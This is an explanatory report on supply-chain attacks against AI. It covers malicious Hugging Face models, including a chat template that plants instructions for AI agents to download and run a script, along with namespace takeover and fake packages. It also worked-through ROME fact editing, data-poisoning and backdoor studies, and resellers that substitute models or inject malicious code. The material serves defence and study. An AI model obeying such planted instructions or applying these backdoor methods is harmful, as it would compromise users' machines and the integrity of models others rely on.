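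On 24 November 2026 the software-security company JFrog found a password-stealing program labelled "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", after Meta's Llama models. An AI agent had built it and uploaded it to Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's machine and leaked the agent's credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

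Attackers who want passwords or computing power don't need a working model, because their code runs before the user notices that anything is missing. An attacker who wanted to change a victim's AI system would need the counterfeit to answer convincingly for weeks or months. The empty repositories are therefore good evidence of theft and mining, but they provide almost no evidence about whether attackers also try to alter weights.

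### A scan of every public model

Two days after JFrog's discovery, the open-source security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five were malicious and together had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The title counts each download as a victim, but one person can download a file several times, and merely loading one of the five models did not infect anyone.

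All five malicious models used GGUF, a format that packs a model into one file so people can run it on their own computers. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 repositories containing GGUF files. Besides the weights, a GGUF file normally contains a chat template, which assembles the text sent to the model.

An account called Mir2k published two of the malicious models and advertised them as "uncensored", meaning modified to refuse fewer requests. Each file also contained a Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker remote control. The software that runs GGUF models ignored this program, so at first it did nothing and the models worked normally. On 26 November, a few days after the uploads, the attacker changed both chat templates so that the models began each answer with a command for the user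 to run. The hidden program started only if the user ran that command.

An account called timdedid published the other three, which were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model under different names. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their chat template added a hidden instruction telling any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Malspark could not recover the program the script was meant to deliver, so the attacker's final aim is unclear.

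ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads to Mir2k's models and 482 to timdedid's. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that would lead them to start it. Many of those downloads may therefore have done no harm, unless the users later updated their copies.

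Hugging Face disabled all five repositories soon afterwards. Faisal reports that the download count had reached 2,807 by then. The removal did not affect copies elsewhere. In *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, Cornelißen (2026) reports finding one on 29 November in the public library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Its cryptographic hash matched that of a malicious file from the scan, and its page showed 173 downloads.

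Researchers had already demonstrated malicious templates and malware hidden in model files, but Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker combining them as Mir2k did. In neither campaign did the attack depend on altered weights. Malspark's cleaning tool removes the hidden program and the malicious template while leaving the weights as they were. (The Safetensors format rejects files with extra material after the weights, but a Safetensors model can still come with a malicious template.)

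The scan looked for hidden programs and suspicious templates, so it would not detect a model in which only the weights had been changed. One such model is PoisonGPT, which researchers published under a look-alike name in 2023 as a demonstration. The scan is strong evidence that the attacks it looked for were rare on the day it ran, but only weak evidence about altered weights. It did not cover datasets.

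### Why so many names and so few malicious files?

At the rates in the 2025 survey, a hub with 3.27 million models would have about 5,000 squatting names, about 525 of them suspicious. Malspark found five malicious models. The two results are compatible, largely because publishing a misleading name is much easier than building an attack, and many people who publish misleading names never build an attack.

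Some counterfeit repositories contain no files. Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, and 12 of them were empty placeholders named after models that people expected companies to release. A survey of names might count all 12, but a scan of files would miss them. The placeholders may not have been harmless, because an attacker can reserve a name early, wait for the real release and add a file when people start searching for it. Mir2k similarly uploaded its two working models days before changing their templates.

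The scan also counted only what was still online. Hugging Face had already removed the counterfeit Privacy Filter, the most popular mining repository, the fake Qwen2 model from March and the 13 repositories that JFrog found. All of these attacks used Python code or pickle files rather than the GGUF techniques that Malspark detected, so the scan might have missed some of them even if they had still been online. The investigations from 2026 described so far cover 57 repositories, or about one for every 57,000 public models on the hub in November. Others have certainly gone unreported.

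Some malicious pages on Hugging Face are in Spaces, which are meant for small applications, rather than in model repositories. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes 3,501 Spaces that promoted fake cheating tools for video games. At least one of the installers carried a program that steals information. Including these Spaces would add thousands to a count of malicious material on Hugging Face, although none of them is a counterfeit model.

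A malicious file doesn't need a squatting name. The accounts "Mir2k" and "timdedid" don't imitate any AI company. Both offered models as unofficial modifications and used the names of popular models, as thousands of honest publishers do. The 525 suspicious names and the five malicious models may overlap very little.

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had automatically flagged as unsafe. These models are not all malicious, since a flag may mean only that a file uses a risky format or contains an operation that someone could abuse. One of them, a model that classifies opinions as positive or negative, has more than 655,000 downloads.

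Nguyen and colleagues found that 3,757 of the flagged models appeared in open-source code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They looked for recurring patterns in how that code used the models and found no sign in them that anyone verified where a model had come from. A program written this way would also load a counterfeit.

### Fake AI libraries

Programmers often use a company's model by installing a code library instead of downloading weights. On 29 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek had just become world-famous for its R1 model, a user called bvk uploaded two packages to the Python Package Index, "deepseeek" (with an extra "e") and "deepseekai". The account had existed since June 2023 but had never published anything.

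The packages added new commands to the user's computer. According to Positive Technologies' *DeepSeek popularity exploited in latest PyPI attack*, when someone ran one of these commands, the packages stole information about the user and the computer, along with its environment variables. Environment variables are settings that programs read when they start, and developers often use them to store passwords and access keys.

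Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, detected the packages within minutes. According to SecurityWeek's *Developers Targeted With Malware Disguised as DeepSeek Package*, the index's administrators removed the packages within an hour of publication, but they were still downloaded more than 200 times. The download count doesn't measure thefts, because automated copying services and security scanners also download new packages, and a package stole data only if the person who installed it ran its command.

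These packages were malware and contained neither a model nor training data. But if a stolen environment variable held a key that allowed changes to a company's stored datasets or models, the thief could later use it to alter them. Nobody has reported that the bvk account did this, and stolen keys have more obvious uses, such as running computing jobs at the owner's expense.

Attackers have since published fake packages on a much larger scale. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports nearly 800 malicious packages in 48 hours on npm, the main registry for JavaScript libraries. The packages infected Windows, Mac and Linux computers as soon as a program imported them, and installed tools for remote control and data theft. An AI assistant might plausibly invent the names they used but, as with the phantom domains, that doesn't show that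 an assistant sent anyone to them.

### When an abandoned account name changes hands

A developer can receive a counterfeit even after copying the correct name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a study for Unit 42, found that Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a deleted account. A program that loads a model as "Author/ModelName" downloads whatever is currently at that address. If someone else has recreated the account and model names after the original account was deleted, the program receives the new owner's files.

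The researchers illustrate this with an imaginary company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI simply deletes its account, programs that use the model stop working, which at least gives their maintainers a chance to notice before an attacker claims the name.

A transfer is harder to notice. Suppose another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes DentalAI's old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. But if an attacker registers "DentalAI" and uploads a model called "toothfAIry", that model takes precedence over the redirect, and the programs switch to it without interruption.

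Saraf and Balassiano tested the problem on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. They searched each service's catalogue for models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they claimed one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to them. When they deployed the models, the code ran and gave them access to each hosting environment. On Vertex AI the environment was an isolated container with limited permissions, and on Azure they obtained the hosting environment's permissions. They removed the malicious code after each test.

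The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, containing model names that an attacker could claim. One popular project used such a name as its default, so it applied to every user who did not choose another model. Kaggle, Google's data science site, also listed several vulnerable models, so its users could have received a replaced model without visiting Hugging Face.

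Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks its catalogue every day for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI's customers but not programs that download directly from Hugging Face. When the study appeared in September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying risk unresolved. They recommended pinning, which here means requesting one exact version of a repository instead of the latest files under its name.

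The successful takeovers are good evidence that the method works, but both were the researchers' own tests, so they don't show how often criminals use it. Both delivered malware, but an attacker who controlled an abandoned name could instead upload a working model with altered weights. Any program that still requested the old name would then use the altered model.

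## How does a counterfeit model or dataset change what an AI system does?

In experiments, researchers have changed what a model does both by altering its weights directly and by poisoning the data used to train it.

### PoisonGPT

The best-known altered model with a look-alike name dates from 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, a free language model with about six billion weights from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the altered model named Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. It still answered another question correctly. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h" in the real name, and imagined a school using it for a history chatbot.

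Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two researchers announced that the model was malicious, but the researchers kept a copy under the name of their company, Mithril Security. The company was about to launch a tool for proving where a model came from, so it had a commercial reason to stress how hard such tampering is to detect. Huynh and Hardouin were more worried about the edit itself than about the misspelt name. They thought the name was fairly easy to defend against, because it depends on a user's mistake and only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to the genuine account.

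### How to edit one fact

They used rank-one model editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study where models store facts. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In part of each layer, the model multiplies a list of numbers representing the subject, called the key, by a matrix of weights. The result, called the value, encodes what the model associates with that subject. ROME changes one such matrix in a middle layer.

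The method first finds the subject's key, *k*\*, by averaging the model's internal numbers over short texts that end with the subject. It then searches for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model give the new answer. Finally, it replaces the old matrix *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where *Λ* = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

The difference *v*\* − *Wk*\* is between the value the attacker wants and the one the model currently produces. The matrix *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, measures how heavily each direction among the keys is used in ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse shifts the change toward directions that are seldom used in ordinary text.

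For example, suppose keys and values have two numbers each instead of thousands. A higher first number in a value makes the model more likely to answer with an American name, and a higher second number makes a Russian name more likely. The matrix *W* has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 0), and the key for "first man on the moon" is (1, 1). Multiplying *W* by this key gives the value (4, 1), so the model answers with the American name. The layer also stores 100 other subjects, of which 99 have the key (1, 0) and one has the key (0, 1). *C* therefore has the rows (99, 0) and (0, 1).

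The attacker wants the value (1, 4), which differs from the current value by (−3, 3). The vector *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (1/99, 1), and its product with *k*\* is 100/99. Dividing the difference by this product gives *Λ* = (−2.97, 2.97). The new matrix has rows (1.97, −0.97) and (1.03, 2.97).

| Subject | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First man on the moon | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 4) |
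| 99 other subjects | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1.97, 1.03) |
| One other subject | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (−0.97, 2.97) |

The edit flips the target's answer and barely changes the values for 99 of the 100 other subjects, but it also flips the answer for the remaining one. A real matrix has far more directions, so few subjects are affected this way. Those with keys similar to the target's are the most likely to be affected.

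### Can benchmarks catch such an edit?

Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and altered models on one benchmark, ToxiGen, and found that accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that evaluation can hardly detect such an edit. But ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic statements about groups of people, so the score would probably have stayed the same even if the edit had also damaged the model's knowledge of every other moon landing.

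Later work better supports a narrower claim, that general benchmarks usually don't detect a single edit. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) reports almost unchanged scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning after one malicious edit. Meng and colleagues had already explained that this happens because questions drawn from a huge range of facts seldom concern anything close to the edited one. When they edited an older model, GPT-2 XL, its accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after.

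"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" introduces a harder test, which asks about other subjects that share the original correct answer. After editing, GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, gave the correct answer a higher probability than the false one on 78.9% of these questions, down from 83.0% before. A benchmark can therefore detect the damage if it asks about the right related subjects, but a tester who knows which subjects to choose could ask about the edited fact directly.

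Some edits also do wider damage. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's average perplexity from 17.80 to 44.51, which a general test should detect. The average may exaggerate an attacker's risk of detection, though, because a few edits wreck the model and an attacker can discard those before publishing.

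Inspecting the weights has proved more promising than asking the model questions. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) showed that a classifier can tell edited facts from unedited ones by examining the model's internal states. *Position* (2025) points out that such a detector needs a list of facts to check, which a defender rarely has. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. Their system, trained on 600 edited matrices, recovered the false answer from a new edited matrix in 97.6% of cases for GPT-J. Removing the matrix's strongest components also restored the original answer in up to 80% of cases on GPT-J and 94% on GPT-2 XL, but only 63% on the newer Qwen2.5.

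These methods work because a single edit stands out strongly in one matrix, but other alterations may not. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the American intelligence agencies, found that statistical inspection of weights works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones. PoisonGPT was supposedly an exact copy, so comparing the file's cryptographic hash with that of EleutherAI's original would have exposed the change without any benchmark.

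### How training ties a trigger to a response

An attacker who supplies only data relies on the victim's training to change the model's weights. During training, the model predicts an answer for each example, and the training program compares it with the answer in the dataset. The program then uses the gradient of the error to move each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Poisoned examples change the weights through this same process.

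Suppose a company downloads a counterfeit dataset to train a model that sorts customer reviews into positive and negative. The dataset contains 1,000 complaints, of which 900 are correctly labelled "negative". The attacker has inserted the nonsense word "quindle" into the other 100 and labelled them "positive".

The model has two weights, both starting at zero. The complaint weight applies to every complaint, and the trigger weight applies only when "quindle" is present. If *s* is the sum of the weights that apply, the model gives the label "positive" a probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). After each pass through the data, each weight changes by 0.01 times the sum of (*y* − *p*) over the examples it applies to, where *y* is 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative".

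On the first pass, *p* is 0.5 for every complaint. The 900 ordinary complaints push the complaint weight down by 450 units and the poisoned ones push it up by 50, so it falls to −4. Only the poisoned complaints affect the trigger weight, which rises to 0.5. The model now classifies nearly everything as negative, which is right for the ordinary complaints but leaves a large error on each poisoned one. Raising the trigger weight reduces those errors without creating new ones elsewhere, so training keeps raising it.

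| Passes through the data | Chance of "positive" without the word | Chance of "positive" with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 15% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 41% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 56% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 80% |

The company has now trained a backdoor into its own model. Ordinary complaints will not reveal it, because the model handles them correctly.

If the attacker mislabels the same 100 complaints without inserting a word, the result is a general bias. The model can't distinguish the mislabelled complaints from the others, so its best fit is a 10% chance of "positive" for every complaint. Adding another 9,000 correctly labelled complaints would reduce that to 1%. Those extra complaints wouldn't weaken the backdoor, because they lack the trigger word and so never push its weight down.

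In practice, the boundary between a biased model and a backdoored one is less sharp. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers that can be as broad as a topic or a writing style, and a model that answers badly whenever politics comes up could be called either biased or backdoored. Large models also have no separate weight for each word. They store a learned response across many weights that also serve other purposes, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor, which it cannot do in the example.

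### The role of clean data

The clean complaints keep the behaviour hidden. If the company trained only on the 100 poisoned complaints, both weights would always receive the same correction. With each at 2, for example, the model would call a complaint positive 98% of the time with the word and 88% of the time without it, which anyone would notice.

Poisoned data that has no visible effect alone can create a backdoor when clean data is added. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for other users. A copy trained on the combined lists answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael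 in German, and none of the others.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always occur together. Training therefore attributes the German influence mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the influence, leaving the name as the only explanation. The model predicts that the fraction of the trait that appears in conversation is

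*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀)).

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists changing the response to the task and to the name, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, *L* is 0.03 for the 5,000 poisoned lists alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean lists are added. The formula matches the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why a very large amount of poisoned data sometimes works without clean data.

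A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own may find nothing wrong and still be at risk, because the developer's own clean examples could then supply the missing contrast.

### Poison with correct labels

A human reviewer would easily spot the mislabelled complaints. In a "clean-label" attack, every poisoned example has a label that a reviewer would accept. For example, the attacker could put "quindle" only in reviews that really are positive. This is less effective if the reviews are glowing, because the model can predict the label without the word. If the model gives "positive" a 98% chance, the error is only 0.02. If a review is lukewarm and the model gives "positive" a 60% chance, the error is 0.40, and training changes the trigger word's weight by 20 times as much.

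Text generators offer more ways to hide poison, because an acceptable answer can still teach something unwanted. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for the name of a bird, answered with obsolete names from an 1838 book. Adding 20,000 answers with current names raised the share of unrelated replies written in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger name. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a similar problem with safety training, in which the poisoned answers are just the word "Sure". A filter that searches for harmful answers would find nothing in either case.

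### How much poison is enough?

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look safer, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

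The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated every combination three times, making 72 models. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, which was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

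The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The team counted it as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50, and it rose by more than 200 in every model trained on 250 or more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't make it more resistant.

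Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. But they tested no model with more than 13 billion weights, and they did not put the pretrained models through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They placed the poison in the data themselves and say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. The number 250 may not apply to more complicated behaviour.

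A few hundred poisoned documents may not be enough to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tried this with 250 poisoned documents, and the attack failed in all five runs, on models of 0.6 to 4 billion weights. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the command in about half of its attempts at test prompts containing the more effective of two triggers. Given 32 attempts at each of these prompts, it ran the command at least once for 92.7% of them.

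Hu and colleagues' results also leave some doubt about whether only the number of documents matters. With the less effective trigger, 50,000 documents produced a success rate of 20.8% in a model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in a larger model trained on 100 billion. The difference may be chance, since each figure comes from a single run and repeated runs in the same study varied widely, but it is still a reason not to assume that a fixed number of documents is enough for every model.

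Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, is closer to what most users of a counterfeit dataset would do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 poisoned examples among 24,500 were enough to make a similar backdoor work more than 90% of the time.

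Teaching a model to misuse its tools seems to take more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that across 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded at about 1,000. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

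The publisher of a counterfeit dataset controls every example in it and can easily include 90 or 1,000 bad ones. An attacker who instead posts documents on the open web also has to get them past the filters that companies apply to pretraining data.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

After pretraining, developers fine-tune most models on good examples, train them to prefer safer or more helpful answers, and use reinforcement learning to reward successful results. The attacker's trigger might not appear in the training data for any of these stages.

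Sanderson and colleagues found that clean preference training reduced their backdoor's success to nearly zero, but they conclude that such training "deactivates rather than eliminates" the backdoor. In one test, splitting a small amount of poison between the fine-tuning data and the preference data worked better than putting the same total in the preference data alone. With another form of preference training, the poison in each dataset had little effect by itself, but the two together revived the backdoor.

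Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, examined a case closer to downloading a counterfeit model. They inserted a backdoor into three coding models that made the models send out stored credentials when a file contained a trigger. They then trained the models further on clean programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might.

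| Model size (weights) | Success before further training | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each percentage comes from 100 test inputs, so one percentage point represents one answer. Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, but reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The researchers also prepared a version of the 7-billion-weight model to resist later training, and its backdoor still worked 76% of the time after that training.

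In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the stronger backdoor persisted almost unchanged through later training. Its success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. An otherwise identical model without the poison never ran the command, which is good evidence that the poisoned documents caused the behavior. After pretraining, the poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general tests, at 58.5% and 58.3% respectively.

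The findings may conflict partly because the later training had different content. Sanderson and colleagues' preference data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, which is the behaviour the backdoor was meant to switch off. Clean programming examples don't teach an agent to reject an attacker's command, although they can overwrite some of the weights involved. The resistant version of Zhan and colleagues' model shows that how the attacker planted the backdoor also matters.

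Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes models whose backdoor almost never activated after fine-tuning but became stronger during ordinary reinforcement learning. A developer who tested such a model before reinforcement learning could easily have declared it clean. According to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is an unsolved problem.

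### Has this happened to a deployed model?

None of these studies reports a deployed model that a counterfeit dataset has poisoned. In every experiment, the researchers put the bad examples in the training data or altered the model themselves. Their results show that training on poisoned data can change a model. They don't show how often anyone trains on a counterfeit, and neither does the 2025 count of look-alike dataset names on Hugging Face.

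## How can a fake AI service corrupt the data its customers train on?

Developers often train one model on another's answers. A company might pay for access to a strong model, have it label 50,000 customer messages, and train its own small model on the labels. It might also buy synthetic examples, such as invented conversations, or use distillation, training a model to imitate another's outputs. In each case the company trains on whatever the service returns, so whoever runs a fake service controls that training data. The company also can't check the answers against the known cryptographic hash of an original file, because the service produces each answer on request.

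Programs reach a model through an application programming interface (API), an address that accepts questions and returns answers. A customer can switch to a reseller by changing that address. The reseller is supposed to forward each question to the real model, but it can read and change every question and answer, even when its connections to the customer and the model are both encrypted.

Many customers use resellers because the official service is too expensive or unavailable in their country. Qian (*ChinaTalk* newsletter, 2026) describes "transfer stations" that sell Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Some resold answers end up in training data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using resellers to get around Anthropic's restrictions and collecting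 over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping this, and its account does not mention resellers altering answers.

Resold answers may also reach people who have never dealt with a reseller. According to Qian, Chinese developers say that some operators sell their customers' logs as training data, although nobody has verified how common this is. Hugging Face already hosts several datasets of Claude's reasoning whose source is unclear.

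### Do resellers supply the model they advertise?

Researchers call it model substitution when a service advertises one model and answers with another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a compressed copy and an entirely different model.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the published code of research papers for such services and identified 17 "shadow APIs", resellers that bypass regional restrictions and don't disclose where their answers come from. The services' addresses appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The team tested only three of the services, so the 187 papers don't necessarily have wrong results.

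Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from each of the three. They checked each model's identity with LLMmap, a program that asks a model a set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
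| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Another DeepSeek version | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which reasons less | 2 |

Four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model than the advertised one, so cost-cutting can't explain every mismatch. Fingerprinting errors probably can't explain them all either. When the researchers tested LLMmap on services whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 honest services would produce less than one false alarm on average. However, the test covered only three advertised models, and the error rate could be higher for others.

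The largest fall in accuracy came from a model that passed the identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers supplied the real model but reduced how much it reasoned before answering. Whatever the cause, a customer who bought 10,000 medical labels at these rates would get about 6,300 wrong labels instead of 1,600.

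*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten commercial resellers with classifiers trained on the official models' answers. The GPT-5 classifier recognised 97% of the official model's answers. It recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers from each of the nine resellers that offered GPT-5, so some resellers appear to supply the model they advertise.

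The most recent audit, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026), compared 20 resellers of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with the official services. It used questions that the real models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. It flagged seven of the ten low-priced resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. In the worst case, what one reseller sold as Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service. The difference between the price groups could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), and Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and accuracy.

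A low score doesn't prove that a service substituted another model, because an added instruction can also worsen a genuine model's answers. In an early trial, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after Wu and colleagues removed an instruction about refusing.

A reseller that passes the test may still take some of its answers from another model. The researchers simulated a reseller that took a quarter of its "Astra" answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, and their test flagged it only 4% of the time. One real reseller matched the official Astra in the first round but was 25 percentage points behind when they tested it again 11 to 18 days later. A customer who checks a reseller once and then spends a month collecting training data could store thousands of answers from a different model.

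### Resellers that change the answers

Some resellers add malicious material to the answers they pass on. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, examined 28 paid and 400 free services and found that nine of them, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code. One service also took cryptocurrency from a wallet that the researchers set up as bait. The immediate danger is that an AI agent may run the malicious code. But if a customer saves the answers to train a coding model, the code also becomes part of the dataset.

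Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary coding and installation requests. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that 2.1% of the resellers in their sample inserted code. If the same share of all resellers did so, a random group of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent only single, harmless requests, which might not trigger an attack aimed at agents.

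Another finding by Wu and colleagues may matter more for training data. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The resellers may have been adding their own long instructions to each request, or they may have been reporting false token counts. A hidden instruction could influence every answer a customer stores, possibly in ways nobody could see in the text.

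### How a model picks up a trait from unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs never mention the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train the student on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before training. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the number lists taught a model to answer in German in the same way.

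The effect is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, meaning that both started as copies of the same trained model. A simplified model with two weights shows why. Suppose the instruction makes the teacher behave as if its weights had changed by *d* = (0, 1), which raises its "cat score" by 1. Its number answers depend on the two weights in the proportions *n* = (2, 1), so they shift by *n*·*d* = 1. Training the student to reproduce this shift changes its weights by

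*n*(*n*·*d*)/(*n*·*n*) = (0.4, 0.2).

The student's cat score rises by 0.2, so training on numbers alone has given it a fifth of the preference. In this model, training never moves a student with the same base as the teacher away from the teacher's trait, because the student's movement along *d* is (*n*·*d*)²/(*n*·*n*), which can't be negative. In a student with a different base, the same weights affect the cat score differently. If they affected it in the proportions (1, −2), the same training would change the score by 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.

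Most experiments agree with this account. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and another open model, OLMo. But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small models and counted how often a student favoured the target animal more than every comparison student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

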